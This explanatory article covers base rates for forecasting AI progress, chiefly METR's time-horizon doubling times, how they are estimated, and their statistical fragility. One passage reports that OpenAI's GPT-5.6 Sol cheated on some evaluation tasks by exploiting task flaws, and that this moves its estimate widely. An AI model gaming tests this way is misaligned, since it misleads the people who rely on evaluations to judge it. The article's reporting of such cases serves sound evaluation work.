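# Base rates for extrapolating AI capability trends

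## What a base rate for AI progress is

A base rate is a rate from past cases that a forecaster uses as a starting point. Suppose someone wants to know whether a new restaurant will still be open in five years. They could study its menu, owner and street, an approach psychologists call the inside view. Or they could take the outside view and start from past cases, by finding what share of similar restaurants stayed open that long, then adjust for the details of this one. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularised the distinction, thought that people make over-optimistic plans because they neglect the outside view.

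The base rate in the restaurant case is the frequency of an event, measured as the share of new restaurants that survive. AI has few comparable events to count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, has never arrived, so there are no arrivals to count. Forecasters also have little track record to rely on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

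So people who forecast AI often use a different kind of base rate, the growth rate of a quantity. For example, if a measure of capability has doubled every few months, the forecaster assumes it will keep doubling at that pace and estimates when it will reach a given level. From here on, "base rate" means this kind of growth rate.

The drawback of the switch is that AI progress is a single history, whereas a hundred restaurants are a hundred more or less independent cases. If capability has doubled ten times, those doublings are not ten independent cases, because a small group of companies with similar methods and rising budgets produced most of them. And just as the restaurant forecaster has to decide which restaurants count as similar, the AI forecaster has to decide whether to use the growth rate since 2019, since 2024, or over the last twelve months.

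### The quantity and its two growth rates

Calculating a growth rate requires a measure that stays comparable for years, and AI long lacked one. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get top scores on any given benchmark (a fixed test of AI ability), researchers write a harder one, and nobody can combine the scores on the two into a single trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem by rating tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, by how long they take a skilled person.

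A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability.

The other common measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. ECI growth is measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

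In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of frontier models (the most capable measured when they came out) had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. The tasks had changed in the meantime. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*.

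A forecaster could use a doubling time of seven months as the base rate because that estimate covers more history, or 3.6 months because it is more recent. The doubling time may also vary too much for any single number to serve as a base rate.

### Doubling times, straight lines and curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double, and under exponential growth this stays constant. If the quantity is H today and the doubling time is d, then after a time t it will be H × 2^(t/d). Setting t to one year gives the conversion that most of the debate relies on:

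yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

A doubling time of 207 days means growth of about 3.4x a year, while one of 89 days means about 17x. The second doubling time is a little less than half the first, but the yearly growth factor is about five times as large because the doubling time is in the exponent. The gap grows much larger over several years.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
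|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 2.8x |
| 12 months | 2x | 8x |
| 207 days (about seven months) | 3.4x | 39x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | about 1,000x |
| 89 days (about three months) | 17x | about 5,000x |

A forecaster who uses METR's older figure expects time horizons to grow roughly fortyfold in three years, while one who uses the newer figure expects them to grow roughly a thousandfold.

Dividing the elapsed time by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the total growth, gives the doubling time. In METR's original data, GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about six years later, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon grew 1,500x, or about 10.6 doublings. Seventy-two months divided by 10.6 is 6.8 months, close to what METR got by fitting a line through all the models.

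Charts of such growth nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The distance from one minute to two is the same as the distance from ten hours to twenty. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A reader who forgets the scale can underestimate how fast the growth is.

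Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends upward. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into 70 months. No real quantity can do that, so any such curve must eventually fail. It can still fit the data for a while, though, and a forecaster who extrapolates it will predict much earlier dates for a given level of capability than one who keeps the doubling time fixed.

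*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, discusses METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It argues that if this acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on the compounding. If the doubling time drops once, from seven months to 3.6, and then stays there, growth is faster but still exponential. This is eventually much slower than superexponential growth, although the two can be very hard to tell apart over a short run of noisy data.

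### Moore's law as a precedent

The best-known growth rate in technology comes from Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and projected that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

The Indian Express, in a feature on METR, describes Moore's law as a yearly doubling that held for more than 50 years. Growth did stay exponential for that long, but at a slower rate. Fifty yearly doublings would multiply the number of components by about a million billion, whereas doubling every two years over the same period multiplies it by about 34 million. Even over ten years, the difference is between 1,024x and 32x.

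The most successful extrapolation of its kind had the right shape from the start, but its author had to halve the growth rate within a decade. METR's revision is almost exactly as large (seven divided by 3.6 is 1.9) but goes in the other direction. A change of this size therefore doesn't prove that there was never a trend.

Moore's law is also weak evidence that an exponential trend will continue. It is famous because it lasted, and hardly anyone remembers the many trends that must have looked straight on a logarithmic chart for six or seven years and then flattened. An outside view of technological trends would have to count those too.

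### Four tests for a rate worth projecting from

It seems reasonable to ask four things of a past growth rate before projecting from it. The rate should change little with the fitting window (the range of model release dates included in the fit), the tasks or the success level. It should follow from a rule that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. It should predict the capabilities of models released later. Finally, forecasters should have reason to expect its causes to persist.

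METR's series looks weakest on stability, because its doubling time changes with the fitting window. In a LessWrong forum post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which is growth of 6.5x, 3.9x and 3.3x per year. A rough calculation from the horizons that Lee lists also shows the doubling time shortening, from 6.3 months between GPT-4 (four minutes, March 2023) and OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes, December 2024) to 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026).

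That second number depends heavily on one model, though. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the range of values that the data leave plausible, runs from about five hours to 66. Using the low end gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, and using the high end gives 2.1 months. Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact.

The rate is more robust to changes in how METR measures. When METR (2026) replaced its first task suite with a revised one, the doubling time over the whole series stayed at 196 days, although METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models, which guaranteed some of the agreement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The time horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling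 time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole line on the logarithmic chart shifts up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people time the harder tasks, though he could not test this. In that case, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is.

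*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the chart keeps its exponential shape at 80% reliability, with shorter horizons. That is encouraging, but the growth rate could still differ between reliability levels.

Measuring a trend on a different kind of work is a harder test of it than measuring it at a different level of reliability. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* compares AI with Wright's law, under which manufactured goods get cheaper as more of them are made. The rate differs by product, and wind turbines get cheaper more slowly than solar panels do. AI could also improve at a different rate on tidy programming tasks than on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this is already happening, and that AI companies' records of their own research work show far slower progress than the benchmarks do.

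An analyst who has already seen the chart can start the window in 2019 or in 2024, include every model or only the frontier ones, and fit a line or a curve. Each choice is defensible, so someone who tries several and keeps the most striking result has learned less than that result suggests. The remedy is to fix the rule first and test it on models released later. METR partly did this, perhaps unintentionally, when it remarked in March 2025 that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Only models released after the remark can confirm it, because the models already in METR's data prompted it.

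In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra describes using the long-run rate to forecast progress in 2026. In January of that year, the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. At a little less than two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was the true one. In early March, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

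The long-run rate predicted poorly here, but one model is not enough to reject it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the five-hour model, so a seven-month doubling time predicts a time horizon of about 6.4 hours. That is barely inside METR's confidence interval. A fair test needs several later models and tasks long enough to measure them properly.

A monthly growth rate describes what happened while certain inputs were growing, and it may not hold if their growth changes. Under Wright's law, for example, cost falls with production, so a steady yearly fall depends on steady growth in production. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review* credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and adds that the method is harder to apply where success is less well defined.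 If reinforcement learning caused the faster doubling, the speedup may not extend to other work. But AI systems that speed up AI research would shorten the doubling time further.

The Indian Express reports that AI companies compete over their time-horizon scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips, hoping to keep those scores rising. The trend may therefore be partly self-sustaining, as long as investors are willing to fund it.

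## How one model's time horizon is estimated

Calculating a model's time horizon is fairly simple. Most of the uncertainty comes from the data, especially for the longest tasks, because METR has few of them and has measured human completion times for even fewer.

### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used METR's first task suite, TH1, which had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps of one to 30 seconds, short enough to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

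One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more.

A program scores every attempt. Some tasks produce a number rather than a pass or a fail, so METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the score the human participants were aiming for, and for RE-Bench it is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Because scoring is automatic, the tasks exclude work whose quality takes judgment to assess.

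To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It drops their failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. If three people need one, two and six hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6, or about 2.3 hours, while the ordinary average is three hours. The geometric mean reduces the influence of one very slow person. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

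When nobody has attempted a task, or nobody has succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long it would take a human. Most long tasks rely on these estimates. In TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

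### From success rates to a time horizon

METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and adjusts the setup using a small set of practice tasks. METR then runs the model six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR calculates the success rates. Because some tasks are close variants of each other, METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no variants.

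The curve that METR then fits is a logistic one:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while an 80% chance means odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. The number a is higher for more capable models, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely, then finds the human time at which the log-odds equal 0 or 1.39.

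Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on TH1. Those two values determine its whole curve. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes log2(289/27) = 3.42 doublings, and the log-odds fall by 1.39 over those doublings. So b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, and a is b × log2(289), or about 3.3. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the log-odds are about −0.70 and the chance of success is 33%.

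| Human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

Around the 50% mark, the curve's predicted success rate drops by only about ten percentage points each time task length doubles, so a five-point error in the model's success rate moves its time horizon by a factor of 1.4. This shallow slope is the main reason time horizons are so imprecise.

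A 50% time horizon of 289 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% is an overall success rate for tasks of about that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

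### How far off a single point can be

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, then refits the curve, and it does this thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5 on TH1, the interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes. On TH1.1, which has more than twice as many long tasks, the estimate became 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is still more than four times the lower end, a gap of about two doublings.

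Changing the task suite shifted the estimates for other models more. The estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4. METR attributes most of these changes to the different tasks and to chance.

At the top of the range, a single task can change the estimate a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. In a research note from March, METR (2026) recalculated the same model's time horizon without the 15% of tasks that are public. It fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

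Errors in the human times also make a model's time horizon less accurate. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, so the strongest models get too much credit for solving them. A rough correction would lower the 50% time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

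The choice of curve also affects the estimate, and until March 2026 METR's fit contained a mistake. Its code penalised steep curves, a form of regularisation meant to keep a fit from becoming too extreme, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Becker's 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 seems to predate the correction. The values for Opus 4.5 in the worked example also predate it.

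The corrected curve can still give odd results. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's record improved, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% ones by up to 100%. Most of these alternatives stay inside METR's confidence intervals, but this is more because the intervals are wide than because the method is precise.

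By February, METR (2026) was describing TH1.1 as "nearly saturated", meaning it had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and now warns that any value above 16 hours on this suite is unreliable. The longer tasks in METR's November update belong to a new suite, TH2.

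OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest spread of estimates. In June 2026 METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a task rather than solving it. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Two of the three are also far above the length of the longest task in the suite, about 30 hours, so they depend on the shape of the curve where METR has no data. METR said it couldn't produce a robust figure for this model, and a forecaster shouldn't pick one of the three.

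### Whether every doubling is equal

METR's formula treats all doublings of task length alike. Going from two minutes to four lowers a model's log-odds by b, and so does going from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

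They compared their results with a version of METR's formula in which every AI has the same b, because METR's March note had found that this version predicted unseen results best. Their first model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log2(human time))

The data determine the shape of f, but a longer task can never count as easier. All 26 AIs share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had earlier tried flexible curves, but they didn't improve its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each AI.

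The second model also starts from f to set each task's difficulty, then adds one adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. An AI's repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, and the model allows for this too. In the data, 83% of the AI–task pairs had all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

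To see whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, rotating until every group had been left out once. They left out whole families so that a model couldn't do well just because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. Both models scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

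The improvement is small for most individual AIs and usually too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Much of the overall improvement comes from AIs with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so these results barely change the most recent points on METR's chart.

The function f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult than a three-minute one, so an AI that can do half of the three-minute tasks needs only a small improvement to do half of the 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold gain and covers the same distance on the chart, but it takes a much larger improvement.

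So doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in capability, and some of those after GPT-4 took little improvement. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, however. Their models don't use release dates, and they treat the growth as an observed pattern. When they plotted each AI's ability (the number a in their second model, after rescaling) instead of its time horizon, the points matched METR's almost exactly. Ability depends on an AI's results across the whole suite, so the flat stretch distorts it much less. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its values in minutes are misleading.

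The shape of f is a bigger problem for extrapolation. The data stop at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason for f to stay straight beyond that. If it flattens, time horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models. If it gets steeper, they could seem to stall while the models keep improving at the same pace.

### Witkin's objections to the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the human times altogether. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful timings per task. It paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most participants would have made more money by working slowly.

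Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were slow because they didn't know the material. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same problems. A task that METR rates at five hours might take an engineer who knows the code one hour. Witkin concludes that METR exaggerates how much skilled work a model can replace.

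METR gave no comment before his article came out, but it has conceded part of this in its own publications. It says an expert would probably take less time than its human times suggest, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Such people are a fair comparison because the models also lack context. In the test on METR's own code, the models did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times and worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. A time horizon in contractor hours is still meaningful, but it is a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's work a model could do.

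Other errors make the estimated time horizons too low. METR leaves out failed human attempts because, it says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But a failure after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises time horizons by 28–47%.

Witkin is right that METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact, and he expects that accounting for the uncertainty in those times would make the intervals enormous. ErnestScribbler calculated that they would become only 14% wider. But that calculation covers only differences between the people METR timed. If all of them were slower than typical engineers, timing more people of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

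He also worries that models may have seen some of the answers during training, since by his count about a third of the HCAST tasks in TH1 have public solutions. The March check is somewhat reassuring, because removing the tasks that METR counts as public changed most 50% time horizons by no more than 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the main exception.

Witkin also thinks that the errors in the human times grow with task length, because expertise probably saves little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a long one. METR would then have overestimated the length of the long tasks most, and growth would be slower than it looks. METR replies that its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even such an error wouldn't change the doubling time much.

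Suppose METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks fivefold relative to the shortest. Correcting this would remove 2.3 doublings. There were about 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, so the long-run trend would still hold, with a somewhat longer doubling time. But there were only 3.6 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour on TH1.1, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the whole error arose in that range, 1.3 doublings would remain.

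METR accepts this weakness. In its note on limitations, it credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. It could be overestimating or underestimating the speedup, given ErnestScribbler's suspicion that more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks.

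## Fitting a doubling time to time horizons

METR gets a doubling time by plotting each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log2(time horizon) = c + s × release date

The slope s is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/s. A slope of 1.86 doublings a year, for example, gives a doubling time of 365/1.86, or 196 days.

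Kwa and colleagues fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which picks the c and s that minimize the sum of the squared misses. A miss is a model's vertical distance from the line, in doublings. A model with twice the predicted time horizon therefore counts the same whether the prediction was two seconds or two hours, and a model that is off by two doublings counts four times as much as one that is off by one.

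The release date is the day the company first announced the model. OpenAI no longer offered GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in their original form. For these early points on the line, METR tested the closest available models, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted them at the original models' release dates.

Only frontier models enter the fit. By METR's count in January 2026, 17 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1 qualified, and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the fitted line, but it also favours overestimates, because a model whose time horizon METR overestimates is more likely to set a record and enter the fit than one it underestimates. This bias grows with the number of models METR tests in a year, so the line could be slightly too steep if METR tests more models now than it did for the early years.

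METR also tried fitting linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The left half of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

That comparison uses data that ends before most of the models that make the series appear to bend upward. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, accepts that there is a good argument for an eventual bend, since an AGI would presumably have an infinite time horizon. But there is little data on what shape the bend would take.

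### Why short windows give unreliable slopes

In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The interval comes from 10,000 rounds of the bootstrap that METR uses for single models. It is much narrower than the intervals for single models because the models share many of their errors. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon rises, and the fitted line moves up without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single model's time horizon.

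However, the bootstrap redraws only the tasks and runs, while the models and the fitting window stay the same. The interval gives an idea of how much the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks, but not on which models companies released or the year in which METR started the line.

A standard formula gives a sense of the missing uncertainty. If the models scatter independently around the true line by a typical amount σ, then

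standard error of s = σ / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where t is each model's release date. The denominator grows with both the number of models and how far apart they are in time. Halving the window halves the distances, which doubles the standard error. It also leaves half as many models, which multiplies the error by another 1.4. With evenly spaced models, the standard error therefore grows by a factor of about 2.8 each time the window is halved.

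Suppose a new frontier model came out every three months, the true doubling time was always 207 days, and each model typically missed the line by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4 up or down). An analyst would then get a doubling time in these ranges 95% of the time:

| Fitting window | Models | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 24 | 194–222 days |
| Three years | 12 | 175–254 days |
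| 18 months | 6 | 135–442 days |

A trend fitted to six models over 18 months could make steady growth look much faster than it is, or less than half as fast. This matters because people look for signs of acceleration in the shortest windows.

A model's influence on the slope is proportional to the distance between its release date and the average release date, which helps to explain METR's revisions. Raising or lowering the estimated time horizon of a model in the middle of the window shifts the line up or down but hardly tilts it, while the same change at either end tilts it a lot. The choice of where the window starts also determines which model is at the early end and has this larger effect on the slope.

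### METR's doubling times by suite and window

The doubling times that METR has published since January 2026 range from three months to six and a half:

| Task suite and models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| TH1.1, since 2019 (TH1 values before 2023) | 196.5 days | 3.6x |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
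| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10x |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| TH2, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10x |

For TH1, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days over the whole series and 129 to 211 days since 2023. For TH1.1 since 2023, it is 107 to 161 days. METR published no intervals for the two estimates based on models since 2024, which are the least certain because they cover the shortest of the three periods.

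The doubling time depends more on the fitting window than on the task suite. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortens it by about a fifth at most, whereas moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 shortens it by 44% on TH1 and 55% on TH1.1. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times change the doubling time by less than 10%, but that result doesn't cover the choice of window.

The estimated doubling time also depends on where the window ends. In the 2025 paper, it was 143 days on TH1 for models from 2024. By January 2026, the estimate on the same suite for models since 2024 was 109 days, because the window then included models from 2025.

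The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates from the January update that time horizons are growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It notes that METR's earlier suggestion of a speedup in 2024 rested on only six data points. Growth of 10x a year means a doubling time of 110 days, between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so it does not treat the rate from the latest window as the right long-run base rate.

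### Why TH1.1 changed the recent rate but not the long one

TH1.1 keeps 155 of TH1's 170 tasks and adds 73 more from HCAST. Of the 155, 53 have a new definition, a new human completion time or both. The 15 tasks that METR removed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored. METR remeasured 14 models on the new tasks. GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35% for the March 2023 version and 57% for the November 2023 version, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

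In a window that starts in 2023, GPT-4 is at the left end and GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are at the right, so lowering the estimate for GPT-4 and raising the estimates for the other two makes the line steeper. On TH1, the time horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the March version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 minutes to 320, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. About four fifths of the extra growth on TH1.1 comes from METR's lower estimate for GPT-4.

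The shift is larger between GPT-4 (November version) and GPT-5, where the doubling time falls from 159 days on TH1 to 109 days on TH1.1, although neither model had changed.

GPT-4 is close to the middle of the whole series, so lowering its estimate barely changes the slope of the fitted line. METR kept the TH1 values for the earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time calculated from GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 alone is 189 days with the old estimate for Opus 4.5 and 187 with the new one. METR also reports that the points fit the line slightly less closely than before. The long-run doubling times are nearly identical, at 195.8 and 196.5 days, but this doesn't mean that the new tasks confirm the old trend, because the estimates for the earliest models still come from the old tasks.

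METR also switched the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR attributes only a small share of the changes in time horizons to this switch. However, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts or tools suited them.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it is near the start of any window that begins that year. Its estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes with TH1 tasks and Vivaria, which implies a doubling time of 113 days between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. Running the same tasks with Inspect gave estimates of 6 minutes for GPT-4o and 270 minutes for Opus 4.5, which shortens the doubling time to 102 days. Using Inspect with the TH1.1 tasks shortens it to about 93 days. For this pair of models, the switch from Vivaria to Inspect accounts for about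 half of the apparent speedup between suites.

METR noted that its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, this is limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged. A change from 165 days to 131 is large for a suite with so much overlap.

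METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. TH1 and TH1.1 may therefore both be correct but measure slightly different things. METR considers the new suite better overall, but the lack of a rule for choosing tasks is a limitation for a forecaster who wants a base rate from a fixed method.

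The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also affects the January figures, but less. Lowering Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 20% and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would lengthen the doubling time between them from 151 days to 159.

### One endpoint and three starting points

A two-point calculation shows how the choice of window affects the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. The table gives the doubling time from each of three earlier models to Opus 4.5 on the same suite, using the 320-minute estimate and the two ends of its confidence interval, 170 and 729 minutes.

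| Starting model | Days to Opus 4.5 | Doubling time | With Opus 4.5 at 170 minutes | With Opus 4.5 at 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | 986 | 151 days | 176 days | 128 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | 273 | 113 days | 182 days | 76 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) | 109 | 188 days | no growth | 62 days |

Two correct calculations from the same data, ending at the same model, can show growth speeding up or slowing down in 2025, depending on the starting model. Growth is faster from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward than over the period since GPT-4, but from GPT-5 onward it slows to about the long-run rate.

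The last two columns show how much each estimate depends on a single measurement. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's time horizon changes the doubling time by about 25 days either way when growth is measured over 986 days, but over 109 days it is large enough that there could have been no growth. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because an unusually hard set of tasks would also have lowered the starting models' time horizons, but correcting for this would still leave the estimates more uncertain over shorter periods.

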